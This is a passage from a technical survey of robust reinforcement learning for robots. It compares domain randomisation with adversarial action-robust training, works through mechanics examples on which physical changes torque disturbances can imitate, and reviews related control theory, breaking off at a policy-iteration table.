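Raising $\alpha$ works less well when disastrous actions are rare. If only one action in a hundred leads over the edge, random replacement causes a fall at most 1% of the time, even with $\alpha = 1$. The edge path then remains better however much random noise the designer adds, whereas an adversary with $\alpha = 0.03$ still makes the inland path better. The same may well be true of a robot with a dozen motors, because damaging combinations of torques can be a tiny fraction of all combinations. *Rethinking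 Robustness Assessment* (2024), which studies attacks on the controllers of four-legged robots, offers the related hypothesis that draws from a fixed uniform or Gaussian distribution hardly cover the sequences of disturbances that threaten a controller. *Keep on Going* (2025) trained humanoid motion policies against either random perturbations or a learned attacker, with the same perturbation space and size limit for both. The policies trained against the attacker were more robust.

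### The least favourable distribution

There is, under fairly mild conditions, a distribution for which domain randomisation agrees with the worst case. An average over adversaries is never lower than the return against the worst of them, so letting the adversary randomise over its policies does not lower the return that the agent can guarantee. Where a minimax theorem holds, the order of play does not matter either:

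$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J(\pi,\bar\pi) \;=\; \max_\pi \min_{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,\bar\pi)\big] \;=\; \min_{\rho} \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,\bar\pi)\big].$$

The least favourable distribution, $\rho^*$, is the one that attains the minimum on the right. Under $\rho^*$, no policy has an average return above the value of the game. The robust policy achieves at least that value against every adversary, so its average return under $\rho^*$ is also at least that value. It is therefore a best response to $\rho^*$, which means it solves the domain randomisation problem for that distribution.

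Tessler and colleagues proved strong duality for deterministic policies in the PR-MDP, so $\rho^*$ can put all its weight on one adversary policy. In the edge-path example, that policy is to always step sideways. Domain randomisation with this $\rho^*$ amounts to ordinary training in one unusually hard environment.

However, the designer needs $\rho^*$ before training starts. Beside a drop, the worst step is obviously sideways. But the worst torque to apply to a walker in mid-stride depends on how well the walker recovers from each possible stumble, and that depends on the policy it has learned, so finding $\rho^*$ generally requires solving the game.

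Even when $\rho^*$ is known, training against it may produce a fragile policy. In the earlier one-step NR-MDP task with reward $|a + \bar a|/2$, an adversary that always plays 0 is least favourable. Against it, the agent earns 0.5 whether it always plays 1 or tosses a coin between 1 and −1, so training does not favour the coin toss. But if the adversary switches to −1, the first policy's reward falls to 0 while the second's stays at 0.5.

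This is less of a danger in the PR-MDP, where the agent's best action in a state depends on the values of later states but not on the adversary's action in the current one. A policy is therefore robust if it is a best response from every state to an adversary that is worst-case in every state. It may not be robust in states that training never reaches. If the adversary always knocks the walker off the edge, the agent never practises recovering from a shove that only turns it round, and a different adversary could exploit that.

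The least favourable distribution may also be useless in practice. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must decide whether to look for a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and is penalised for a failed attempt. An adversary that may put the bowl in the locked cabinet will do so, and the robot learns not to try. Lanier and colleagues penalise the adversary heavily whenever it picks an environment in which no policy could reach a chosen return. Averaging has a similar weakness. Lee warns that randomising over implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong invariances.

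### Noise that changes and disturbances that last

The equality for a fixed $\rho$ relies on the simulator keeping one adversary policy for a whole run. If it draws a new one at every step, the agent in effect faces a single adversary that plays the average policy, $\bar\pi_\rho(b \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi\sim\rho}[\bar\pi(b \mid s)]$, so the family reduces to one noisier environment.

Suppose a run has two steps and earns 1 only if both succeed. Every step succeeds in one environment and fails in another, and the two environments are equally likely. If the simulator samples an environment once per run, the average return is 1/2. If it samples again at each step, the average is 1/4.

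Suppose a random offset of either +5 or −5 newton metres acts on a joint for 100 steps. If the offset is redrawn at each step, most of the offsets cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 50. If it is drawn once for the whole run, the total is 500 in either direction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. Against a deterministic adversary, the robot learns to lean into the predictable wind, and it may lose its balance when the wind stops. Against an adversary that draws a fresh gust each time, it learns that the wind cancels on average. To prepare for a strong wind that may persist from either side, it needs to train against a distribution of adversaries, with one drawn for each run.

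Published methods differ in when they draw random values. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, defines domain randomisation as drawing the simulator's parameters at every episode (run). *HiLo* applies a random force at each simulation step and a random offset that lasts for the whole episode.

An agent can also learn about a lasting disturbance during the run. Lanier and colleagues model the unknown quantity as a hidden parameter that a policy with memory may discover from its past observations and actions. In the earlier walker example, a policy that recognised the torso's mass at once could walk briskly at 8 and 10 kg and cautiously at 12 kg. Its average return would be about 81 and its worst 54, so neither the brisk nor the cautious policy would beat it on either criterion.

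In any family of environments, a policy that can identify its environment without losing any reward can use the best behaviour for each one, which maximises both the average and the worst case. Domain randomisation and worst-case training over the same family then have a common solution. A real walker, though, needs a few steps to estimate its own weight, and it may fall during them.

Memory does not raise the guaranteed return against a worst-case action adversary. In equilibrium, the adversary follows a fixed, possibly random, rule that depends only on the current state. Against this rule, no policy, with or without memory, can achieve an expected return above the value of the game.

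### A fixed mass and a free adversary

A torso's mass is the same at every step, but an action adversary can push forwards in one state and backwards in the next. This difference matters most when a constant disturbance would hurt in some states and help in others. For example, the walker might go out along an exposed road and back, earning 10 in each direction with a tailwind and 4 with a headwind. A steady wind gives one of each, so the run earns 14 whichever way it blows. An adversary that can reverse the wind produces two headwinds, and the run earns 8. If a sheltered route earns 12 in all conditions, an agent trained on steady winds takes the exposed road, whether it optimises the average or the worst case, while an agent trained against the adversary takes the sheltered route.

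For any policy, then,

$$\text{average over fixed disturbances} \;\ge\; \text{worst fixed disturbance} \;\ge\; \text{worst choice state by state},$$

provided that the free adversary can also produce each of the fixed disturbances. The free adversary is thus the most pessimistic of the three. Without that proviso the order can reverse, since an adversary with $\alpha = 0.01$ may do less harm than a torso of twice the expected mass. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) makes a criticism along these lines: an action-robust MDP limits the adversary's influence by construction, but suits uncertainty about actions better than persistent disturbances to the dynamics.

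### Objectives in between

Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes, interpolates between the two objectives. Applied to a family of randomised environments, it gives ordinary domain randomisation when $\beta = 1$ and approaches the worst case over the same family as $\beta$ approaches 0. Vinitsky and colleagues describe EPOpt, an earlier method that applies this measure to randomised simulators, as a soft version of worst-case training.

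With three equally likely torso masses, the brisk walker averages 20 over the worst third of environments and the cautious one 54. Over the worst two thirds, they average 55 and 57. The brisk walker does better only when $\beta$ exceeds 0.7. The same objective also describes a game in which an adversary may change the distribution over environments, but may not give any environment more than $1/\beta$ times its original probability. With $\beta = 1/3$, the adversary can put all the weight on 12 kg. By choosing $\beta$, the designer therefore limits how far the adversary can shift the distribution towards the least favourable one.

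*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) proposes a soft-robust objective that resembles domain randomisation but averages the transition dynamics before computing the return. This corresponds to redrawing the environment at every step, so in the two-step example it gives 1/4, while domain randomisation gives 1/2. The agents act only in the nominal environment, but each learning update computes the next state in three versions of the simulator, such as three pole lengths in a balancing task. The robust agent uses the lowest of the three estimated values, and the soft-robust agent uses their average. In nine simulated tasks, both coped better with unseen changes than a standard agent did.

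One can also keep the average return as the objective but learn the parameter distribution. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, found that uniform sampling can lead to suboptimal policies with highly variable results. Their algorithm trains more often on parameter settings where the policy's behaviour differs most from its behaviour in a reference environment. Different behaviour doesn't necessarily mean a low return, so the learned distribution need not approach the least favourable one.

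### What has been proved about an equivalence

No one appears to have published a proof that action-robust learning and domain randomisation over physical quantities are the same problem. Tessler and colleagues prove only that action-robust learning is equivalent to a robust MDP. Vinitsky and colleagues write out both objectives and compare them experimentally. They also stress that an adversary confined to actions can represent only a restricted class of dynamics. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists domain randomisation as a separate technique.

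The nearest formal result comes from Lien, Hsieh and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization*. Their adversary alters states instead of actions. After each transition, it moves the robot to the nearby state with the lowest value, within some radius. Let $P_0$ be the nominal dynamics and $P^\pi_\epsilon$ the dynamics under an adversary with the largest permitted radius, $\epsilon$. Lien and colleagues prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any distribution $D$ over dynamics with radii up to $\epsilon$, there is an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 such that

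$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\big[J(\pi, P)\big] = J\big(\pi,\ (1-\alpha)P_0 + \alpha P^\pi_\epsilon\big).$$

(They use $\alpha$ for the nominal share, which is converted here.) They show that the return falls as the radius grows, so the average lies between the nominal return and the return at radius $\epsilon$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the return under the mixture moves continuously between the same two values, so it must equal the average for some $\alpha$.

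Lien and colleagues conclude that domain randomisation with $D$ is equivalent to optimising under such a mixture. The lemma supports only a weaker claim, because the matching $\alpha$ depends on the policy. In the following counterexample, which uses invented numbers, the adversary can strike only once per run and the three radii are equally likely.

| Policy | Radius zero | Medium radius | Largest radius | Average | Matching $\alpha$ |
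|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 30 | 56.7 | 0.62 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63.3 | 0.38 |

Domain randomisation selects policy B. But under a mixture with the same $\alpha$ for both policies, policy A returns $100 - 70\alpha$ and policy B returns $90 - 70\alpha$. Policy A has the higher return for every $\alpha$, so no single mixture leads to the choice of policy B.

The distribution in the lemma is also over perturbation radii. Lien and colleagues do not prove the connection with mass and friction themselves, but cite earlier work by Kuang and colleagues. Their state adversary may put the robot in a state that no action could have produced. So even a version of the lemma with one $\alpha$ for all policies would not link action-robustness to physical domain randomisation.

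Lien and colleagues also bound the gap between average and worst-case returns. For a fixed policy, their bound has the same form as the one that Viano and colleagues quote, so it too is uninformative for many long-horizon tasks. Lien and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and derive a sharper bound for tasks in which rewards and states change smoothly.

### Robustness from entropy alone

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning can also give a policy some worst-case protection, without an adversary or a family of environments. It adds a bonus to the reward based on the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its actions are. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this bonus provides two kinds of robustness, both of which they distinguish from domain randomisation.

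A policy's return with the entropy bonus equals the lowest return, without the bonus, that an adversary can cause by changing the reward function within a certain set. The reward function that gives this minimum is $\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Averaging $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the policy's own actions gives its entropy, which is the bonus.

The result for dynamics is an inequality. Let $J_{\text{ent}}$ be the undiscounted return over $T$ steps, including the entropy bonus. Then

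$$\min_{\tilde P}\, J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; \tilde P, r) \;\ge\; T \exp\big(J_{\text{ent}}(\pi; P, \bar r)\big), \qquad \bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a],$$

where $\mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a]$ is the entropy of the next state. To be robust for the reward $r$, the agent must train on the more pessimistic reward $\bar r$. This is hard to compute unless transitions are equally random everywhere, in which case the entropy term is a constant and the designer can ignore it. The theorem also requires positive rewards and dynamics with finite entropy. A deterministic simulator with continuous states fails the second condition, because the entropy of its next state is minus infinity.

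The adversary in this theorem can make large changes to the dynamics in a few states or small changes in many, within a total budget. When actions are discrete, this budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the run. The resulting family of dynamics differs from the PR-MDP's, and Eysenbach and Levine concede that their method may not be robust over more conventional families.

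They tested maximum-entropy RL on simulated tasks from Tessler and colleagues in which the robot's mass changes after training. With a large entropy bonus, it performed about as well as or better than the PR-MDP and NR-MDP methods. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole, and only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm. The results suggest that robustness to altered mass is weak evidence that an agent needed an adversary, although good scores on the same tests do not make the objectives equivalent.

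In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues dispute part of the reward result. Plots by Eysenbach and Levine suggest that the method is not robust for the reward function it was trained on, and that a stronger entropy bonus may reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues find the opposite on both points when they replace entropy with the policy's divergence from a uniformly random one. For a fixed set of actions, this replacement only subtracts a constant from the objective, so the best policy stays the same.

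Subtracting the constant $\log 2$ changes the set of rewards available to the adversary. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In the entropy version, the worst-case reward is higher than the original by 0.11 for the common action and by 2.30 for the rare one, although an adversary would be expected to lower rewards. Subtracting $\log 2$ turns these changes into −0.59 and +1.61, so the adversary now penalises the common action, and the set includes the original reward. The correction applies only to rewards and does not change the inequality for dynamics.

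Brekelmans and colleagues also show that, under the worst-case reward for the best regularised policy, all of the agent's actions have the same value. Every policy is then optimal for that reward, so training on it without the entropy bonus would not favour the robust policy.

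## Mechanics and linear control: which physical changes an action adversary can imitate

Domain randomisation and training against an action adversary prepare a robot for the same physical change only if altering the motor torques can reproduce the effect of that change. The equations of motion show when this is possible.

### The torque that imitates a different robot

A robot arm with a motor at every joint obeys

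$$M(q)\,\ddot q + h(q,\dot q) = \tau,$$

where $q$ stands for the joint angles, $\dot q$ for their velocities, $\ddot q$ for their accelerations and $\tau$ for the motor torques. The mass matrix $M$ gives the torque that each acceleration requires, and $h$ collects the torques due to gravity, friction and the motion of the other joints.

Suppose the simulator uses $M$ and $h$, but the real arm has $M_r$ and $h_r$. When the agent commands $\tau$, the real arm accelerates at $\ddot q = M_r^{-1}(\tau - h_r)$. To find the extra torque $\delta$ that makes the simulated arm accelerate equally, put this acceleration into $M\ddot q + h = \tau + \delta$:

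$$\delta = (M M_r^{-1} - I)\,\tau + h - M M_r^{-1} h_r.$$

If the simulator adds $\delta$ at every instant, the simulated arm follows the same path as the real one from the same starting state.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, derive the same torque in the form $-(M_r - M)\ddot q - (h_r - h)$, with further terms for contacts and motors. They conclude that randomising a simulator's parameters is equivalent to perturbing its joint torques. They write the perturbation as a function of the state, but it includes the acceleration, which depends on the torque the agent has just commanded.

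$\delta$ is independent of the command only when $M_r = M$ and $h_r$ does not depend on the command. For example, if the friction torque at a joint is $b\dot q$ in the simulator and $b_r\dot q$ on the real arm, then $\delta = -(b_r - b)\dot q$, which depends only on velocity. An unmodelled spring gives a $\delta$ that depends only on the joint angle. A different mass makes $\delta$ depend on the command, and so does static friction, which cancels whatever torque the motor applies to a resting joint, up to a limit.

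### A heavier block

An agent pushes a block of mass 1 across a frictionless surface with a force $u$ between −1 and 1, so the block's acceleration is $u$. A block of mass 1.25 would accelerate at $0.8u$, so an adversary can imitate it by adding a force of $-0.2u$. Imitating a block of mass $m$ takes an added force of $(1/m - 1)u$. An adversary that can add a force of up to 0.25 in either direction can therefore imitate every mass with $|1/m - 1| \le 0.25$, which means masses from 0.8 to about 1.33.

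The NR-MDP covers a different range of masses. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the block receives $0.9u + 0.1\bar u$, and the adversary imitates a mass of 1.25 by playing $\bar u = -u$. It can imitate any mass from 1 to 1.25 but none below 1, because the blend never exceeds the agent's own full force. For any $\alpha$ below 0.5 the range runs from 1 to $1/(1-2\alpha)$. This range agrees with Tessler and colleagues' intuition about heavier robots.

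The PR-MDP can imitate the heavier block only approximately. If the agent pushes at full force for 100 steps and the adversary reverses each push with probability 0.1, the pushes add up to 80 on average, which matches a mass of 1.25. But the total varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 6.

Neither of these adversaries sees the agent's current action. If the agent's policy $\pi$ is fixed and deterministic, the adversary can still work out the action from the state and add $-0.2\,\pi(s)$, but it must change whenever the policy does. Suppose the agent pushes right at full force in some state, and the adversary adds −0.2. If further training makes the agent push left there, the same adversary brings the total force to −1.2, and the block moves as if it were lighter (mass 0.83) instead of heavier.

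A worst-case guarantee survives this problem, because the worst case is taken after the policy is known. Let $J(\pi; m)$ be the return with mass $m$. For every deterministic policy,

$$\min_{|\delta| \le 0.25} J(\pi, \delta)\ \le\ \min_{0.8 \le m \le 4/3} J(\pi; m),$$

since for each of these masses, some permitted adversary moves the block in the same way. (Any energy penalty must depend on the agent's own force, as in the earlier discussion of rewards.) So a deterministic policy does at least as well with any mass in the range as it does against its worst adversary.

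The left-hand side may be much lower than the right. When the agent pushes with a force of 0.1, a mass of 1.25 has the same effect as an opposing force of 0.02, but the adversary can apply 0.25 and push the block backwards. Training against this adversary may produce a more cautious policy than the uncertainty about the mass warrants.

The inequality can fail for random policies. In the block's version of the earlier coin-toss task, the agent tosses a coin to choose whether to push left or right at full force, and the reward is the size of the acceleration. An adversary that cannot see the coin can't reduce the average reward below 1, but a mass of 1.25 reduces it to 0.8. An adversary that sees the action can reduce the reward to 0.75, so a guarantee against that adversary covers the heavier block.

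Whether the adversary sees the action also matters for domain randomisation. If the simulator draws a number $k$ at the start of each run and adds $ku$ to every push, the block behaves like one of mass $1/(1+k)$ under every policy. Drawing $k$ between −0.25 and 0.25 is the same as randomising the mass between 0.8 and 1.33, with the distribution of the mass determined by that of $k$. No fixed distribution over adversaries that see only the state can reproduce this randomisation for all policies.

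Cha and colleagues' training method lies between these cases. At the start of each run, they draw random weights for a small neural network, which then computes a perturbation at every step. Its inputs include the simulated robot's state and the previous action, but not the current action. At 125 actions per second, the previous action may often be a good substitute for the current one.

### Disturbances that the motors cannot produce

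The derivation assumed a motor at every joint. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general form of the dynamics, $\dot x = a(x) + B(x)u$, where $x$ is the state and the matrix $B$ determines how the motors affect it. Control engineers call a disturbance matched if it equals $B(x)w$ for some motor command $w$, and unmatched otherwise.

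A cart on a rail shows the difference. A motor pushes the cart, and a light rod with a weight at its tip stands on a frictionless hinge that has no motor. If the rod has length $l$ and leans at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, and the cart accelerates at $\ddot x$, then

$$l\,\ddot\theta + \ddot x\cos\theta = g\sin\theta.$$

The mass at the tip does not appear in this equation. A heavier weight changes the force needed to accelerate the cart, but not the rod's response to that acceleration, so the change is matched. The adversary can imitate it by applying a force equal to the extra mass times the weight's horizontal acceleration, in the direction opposite to that acceleration.

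The rod's length does appear in its equation of motion. When the cart is not accelerating and the rod leans by 0.1 radians, a 1 m rod has an angular acceleration of about 0.98 rad/s², and a 1.25 m rod has one of about 0.78 rad/s². The motor can give the shorter rod the lower angular acceleration only by accelerating the cart at about 0.2 m/s², but the cart carrying the longer rod is not accelerating. A change in length is therefore unmatched.

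A walking robot has more coordinates that no motor drives directly, including the position and orientation of its torso. When a foot is on the ground, the leg motors can produce part of the effect of a shove by pushing against the floor. When both feet are in the air, joint torques cannot change the path of the robot's centre of mass. For this reason, Cha and colleagues apply forces of up to 80 newtons directly to the robot's base, as well as torques at the joints. They leave out torques on the base, which they assume are negligible.

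In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) add random forces to the simulator's degrees of freedom, including those that no motor drives. This method can therefore produce unmatched disturbances, although it does not search for the worst one.

Changed contacts are usually unmatched too. If the real foot slips where the simulated one grips, the ground exerts a different force on the whole body. Even small errors in pose can change contact forces substantially. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that raising their simulated humanoid by 2 mm roughly halved the upward force from the ground, and tilting it by 2 degrees changed the supporting moment by about 45%.

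Delays and sensor errors are harder to classify because they affect the robot's motion only through its motors. If commands arrive late, $\delta$ is the difference between an old command and the current one. An adversary that stored past commands could reproduce this difference, but it would need twice the agent's maximum force when the agent switches from full force in one direction to full force in the other.

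A sensor error $e$ makes the agent apply $\pi(s+e)$ instead of $\pi(s)$, so the size of $\delta$ depends on how strongly the policy reacts to the error. If a controller applies 100 newton metres per radian, an angle error of 0.02 radians causes a torque error of 2 newton metres. At 500 newton metres per radian, the same angle error causes a torque error of 10 newton metres. An adversary limited to 5 newton metres can therefore imitate this sensor error for the first controller but not for the second. Researchers usually handle sensor errors and delays separately. Cha and colleagues randomise delays of up to 10 milliseconds in addition to their torques, and Valassakis and colleagues add observation noise and delays in one version of force injection.

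Lutter and colleagues define four adversaries, which disturb the state, the action, the observation or the model's parameters. One adversary with a large enough range could cover all four kinds of disturbance, but they warn that it would make the policy too conservative. In their formulas, the worst action disturbance depends only on the state, while the worst parameter disturbance also depends on the agent's action.

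The worst mass for the block is the heaviest one when the agent's push helps and the lightest one when it hurts. The optimal agent in the analysis never pushes in a harmful direction. An adversary that can change the mass at every instant can therefore do no more harm than one that keeps the heaviest mass throughout, so in this simple case a fixed mass and a freely changing mass have the same worst case.

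### Learning the altered actions from a real robot

*Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (Hanna and Stone, 2017) introduced grounded action transformation, which uses the same idea for the opposite purpose. The method alters the agent's actions to make a simulator behave like a particular real robot.

1. Run the current policy on the real robot and in the simulator, and record what happens.
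2. Train a forward model, $f_{\text{real}}(s,a)$, to predict the real robot's next state.
3. Train an inverse model, $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}(s,s')$, to find the action that takes the simulator from $s$ to $s'$.
4. Replace each action $a$ in the simulator with $g(s,a) = f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s, f_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big)$.
5. Improve the policy in the altered simulator, then repeat.

The difference $g(s,a) - a$ corresponds to $\delta$ and depends on both the state and the action. The method can be exact only if some action takes the simulator to the real robot's next state. This is the matching condition applied to one time step.

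Hanna and Stone used the method to teach a two-legged robot to walk 43% faster than the best hand-coded gait. The altered actions must therefore have captured something useful about the robot, though a policy can improve even if the altered simulator is far from exact.

Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) found in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* that the original method handles randomness poorly because its forward model predicts a single next state. Their version samples the next state from a predicted distribution. They tested both methods on a small humanoid walking over artificial turf with foam packing material underneath. After two rounds of training, the robot fell in all ten trials with the original method and in one of ten with the new one, at similar speeds of about 18 cm/s. The uneven ground exerted varying forces on the feet. Such forces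 are not in general matched, but random changes to the actions substituted for them well enough in this test.

Another drawback of using two learned models is that errors in the forward model carry over into the inverse model. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) describes a version that trains the transformation as a whole, which made it more precise with the same amount of real data.

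Later methods learn the correction to the action directly. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that takes the state and the action and outputs a correction. In the paper's example, a robot can jump in simulation only because the simulated motors are too strong, so the network learns to weaken the leg actions until the simulated robot also fails to jump. On a humanoid performing athletic movements, the paper reports lower tracking errors than with domain randomisation or a learned correction to the simulator's state, even though a state correction, unlike an action correction, can represent unmatched changes.

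Fey and colleagues apply a similar correction to the policy's commanded joint positions and leave the simulator's contact calculations unchanged. They trained the correction on 6.5 minutes of walking by a real humanoid. Policies trained with it ran about as fast as policies trained with randomised robot parameters, but used 20% less torque.

But the correction worked well only when the recorded motions started in the simulator with the right contact forces. In a test between two simulators, policies stayed upright for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs when the starting contacts were right, and in 49.8% when Fey and colleagues estimated them more crudely. With the wrong contacts, the network learns to compensate for contact errors as though they came from the motors.

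Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, tested corrections that depend only on recent joint angles and velocities. They used two modified versions of a simulated four-legged robot, one with a spring at one knee and the other with more joint friction and more rotational inertia in the motors. The corrections helped with the spring but did not improve on the original policy with the added friction and inertia.

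We would expect this difference from the derivation above, because a spring's torque depends only on the joint angle, whereas the torque that imitates extra inertia depends on the agent's command. Dao and Fern instead attribute the failure to the difficulty of tuning so many network weights at once, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations. Adjusting the simulator's friction and inertia solved the second problem almost perfectly but failed badly on the spring, which no value of friction or inertia can imitate. So randomising a fixed list of parameters can also miss changes that altered actions can reproduce.

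### From bounded disturbances to stable systems

For linear systems, the small-gain theorem behind H-infinity control gives an exact link between resisting disturbances and keeping a family of systems stable. A system is stable if its state settles down instead of growing without limit.

Let $w$ be a disturbance added to the action, and let $u$ be the controller's action in response. The gain from $w$ to $u$ is the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance, measured by the root of its total squared size over time. Now suppose that $w$ comes from an error in the model, so that $w = \Delta u$, where $\Delta$ is itself a stable linear system. The theorem is an equivalence:

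$$\text{gain from } w \text{ to } u \le c \iff \text{the system is stable for every such } \Delta \text{ with gain below } 1/c.$$

If the block's mass is $m$ instead of the assumed 1, then $\Delta = 1/m - 1$. A controller with a gain below 4 therefore keeps the block stable for every mass from 0.8 to 1.33.

The controller $u_t = -0.5x_t$ halves the state of the system $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ at every step. Adding a disturbance $w_t$ gives $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t$. A long constant disturbance $w$ moves $x$ towards $2w$ and the action towards $-w$, so the ratio of the action's size to the disturbance's size approaches 1. No other disturbance produces a higher ratio, so the gain from disturbance to action is 1. By the theorem, the system is stable for any error in actuator strength below 100%.

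Direct calculation gives a wider range than the theorem. If the actuator delivers $(1+k)u$, then $x_{t+1} = (0.5 - 0.5k)x_t$, which shrinks towards zero whenever $k$ lies between −1 and 3, so errors between −100% and +300% are safe. The theorem gives a smaller range because it ignores the sign of the error. An error of −100% switches the actuator off, and $x$ then never shrinks, so no limit based on size alone could exceed 100%.

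The theorem also covers errors that depend on the past. The upper limit on $k$ falls from 300% to 200% if the extra force $ku$ arrives one step late, and to about 107%, close to the theorem's figure, if it arrives ten steps late.

The equivalence does not apply directly to action-robust reinforcement learning. One reason is that the theorem concerns stability, and a stable robot may still earn a low return. Another is that an adversary with a fixed limit can apply its full force even when the agent applies almost none, whereas an error such as a wrong mass has an effect proportional to the agent's action. Morimoto and Doya's method is closer to the theorem in this second respect, because its bonus weighs the damage against the size of the disturbance. For nonlinear systems such as walking robots, the theorem still gives a sufficient condition for stability, but the gain is usually hard to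 compute.

### Averages and worst cases in linear control

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the average and the worst case over the same family of linear systems. The system is $X_{t+1} = AX_t + BU_t + W_t$, where $W_t$ is random noise and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown. The controller must keep a quadratic cost low, and this cost grows with the size of the states and actions. The designer first runs $N$ experiments, estimates $A$ and $B$ from them, and constructs a region that contains the true values with high probability. Three methods then use the estimate in different ways.

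- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as correct and finds the best controller for it.
- Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the region.
- Robust control minimises the worst case over the region. Here the worst case is the largest gap between the controller's cost and the best possible cost for that system, not the highest cost itself.

The table compares the proved upper bounds on the excess cost, which is the cost above that of the best controller for the true system. Here $F$ measures how much information the experiments give about the unknown parameters, $H$ measures how much errors in the parameters raise the cost, and $d$ is the number of parameters. The last column shows how the number of experiments sufficient for each bound grows with $\lVert P\rVert$, a measure of how costly the true system is to control.

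| Method | Excess cost for large $N$, up to a constant | Experiments that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | $\lVert P\rVert^{10}$ |
| Domain randomisation | $\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ | $\lVert P\rVert^{11}\max(\lVert B\rVert,1)^{16}$ |
| Robust control | $d\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert/N$ | the larger of $\lVert P\rVert^{4}$ and $1/r^2$ |

All three bounds fall in proportion to $1/N$, which for robust control improves on the earlier rate of $1/\sqrt N$. The trace sums the contributions of all the parameters, whereas the robust bound multiplies the largest contribution by $d$, the number of parameters. For example, if one of ten parameters contributes 10 and the others contribute 1 each, the trace is 19 and the robust figure is 100. Earlier work showed that no method can improve on the trace formula for large $N$, apart from constant factors,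 so domain randomisation is efficient in this sense. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control really is slower, but they have proved only an upper bound for it.

Robust control has an advantage when data are scarce. In the table, $r$ is how far the parameters can vary while a controller designed for one system in the region still stabilises every system in that region. The term $1/r^2$ can be as large as $\lVert P\rVert^{10}$, but it is often much smaller.

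Fujinami and colleagues give an example with one state variable, in which the true system multiplies the state by 1.05 at each step, but the estimate is 1.01. The cost function penalises actions heavily, so certainty equivalence chooses a weak controller that subtracts about 4.2% of the state at each step. The true state then grows by about 0.8% per step. Robust control over a region that contains the true value avoids this failure, because a controller that left any system in the region unstable would have infinite cost.

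Domain randomisation also seems to need less data than certainty equivalence, but the proof does not show this, and the table lists a larger data requirement for domain randomisation. Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that a controller that performs well on average does very badly near the true system. They conjecture that the real requirement lies between those of the other two methods.

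The experiments support the conjecture. In a comparison over 500 random seeds on a system with three state variables, domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. On a simulated pendulum, which is nonlinear, domain randomisation again did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce. The pendulum test did not include robust control.

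In the three-variable system, each state variable has its own input, so every error in the estimated dynamics is matched, and an action adversary that saw the state and the action could imitate it. But the robust controller protects against an unknown, fixed $A$ and $B$, not against an adversary that can change its behaviour from state to state, so the comparison does not test action-robust training. The analysis also assumes that the true system is linear and that its parameters probably lie in the region. Fujinami and colleagues leave open what happens when the model has the wrong form, as it usually does for a real robot.

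## Training algorithms and what is proved about them

The equivalence theorem turns robustness over a family of environments into a game between an agent and an adversary, and a training algorithm has to find the agent's best policy in that game. Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that provably does so for the PR-MDP when there are few states and the dynamics are known. The proof does not apply to neural networks, and most later work deals with the problems this causes.

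### Policy iteration for the PR-MDP

Policy iteration, a standard method for solving an MDP, alternates between computing the value of the current policy in every state and using those values to improve the policy. Tessler and colleagues adapt it to two players. Their probabilistic robust policy iteration starts with any adversary policy and repeats two steps.

1. Hold the adversary fixed and find the agent's best policy against it. A fixed adversary only turns the simulator into a different environment, so any method for ordinary MDPs will do.
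2. Compute the value of each state under the current pair of policies. In each state, switch the adversary to the action with the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted next value.

In the earlier choice between a narrow ledge and a wide path, going forward earns 10 on the ledge and 8 on the path, while stepping sideways earns −50 on the ledge and 0 on the path. In this example, $\alpha = 0.1$, there is no discounting, and the adversary starts out harmless.

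| Round | Adversary's policy | Value of ledge | Value of path | Agent's choice | Value at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
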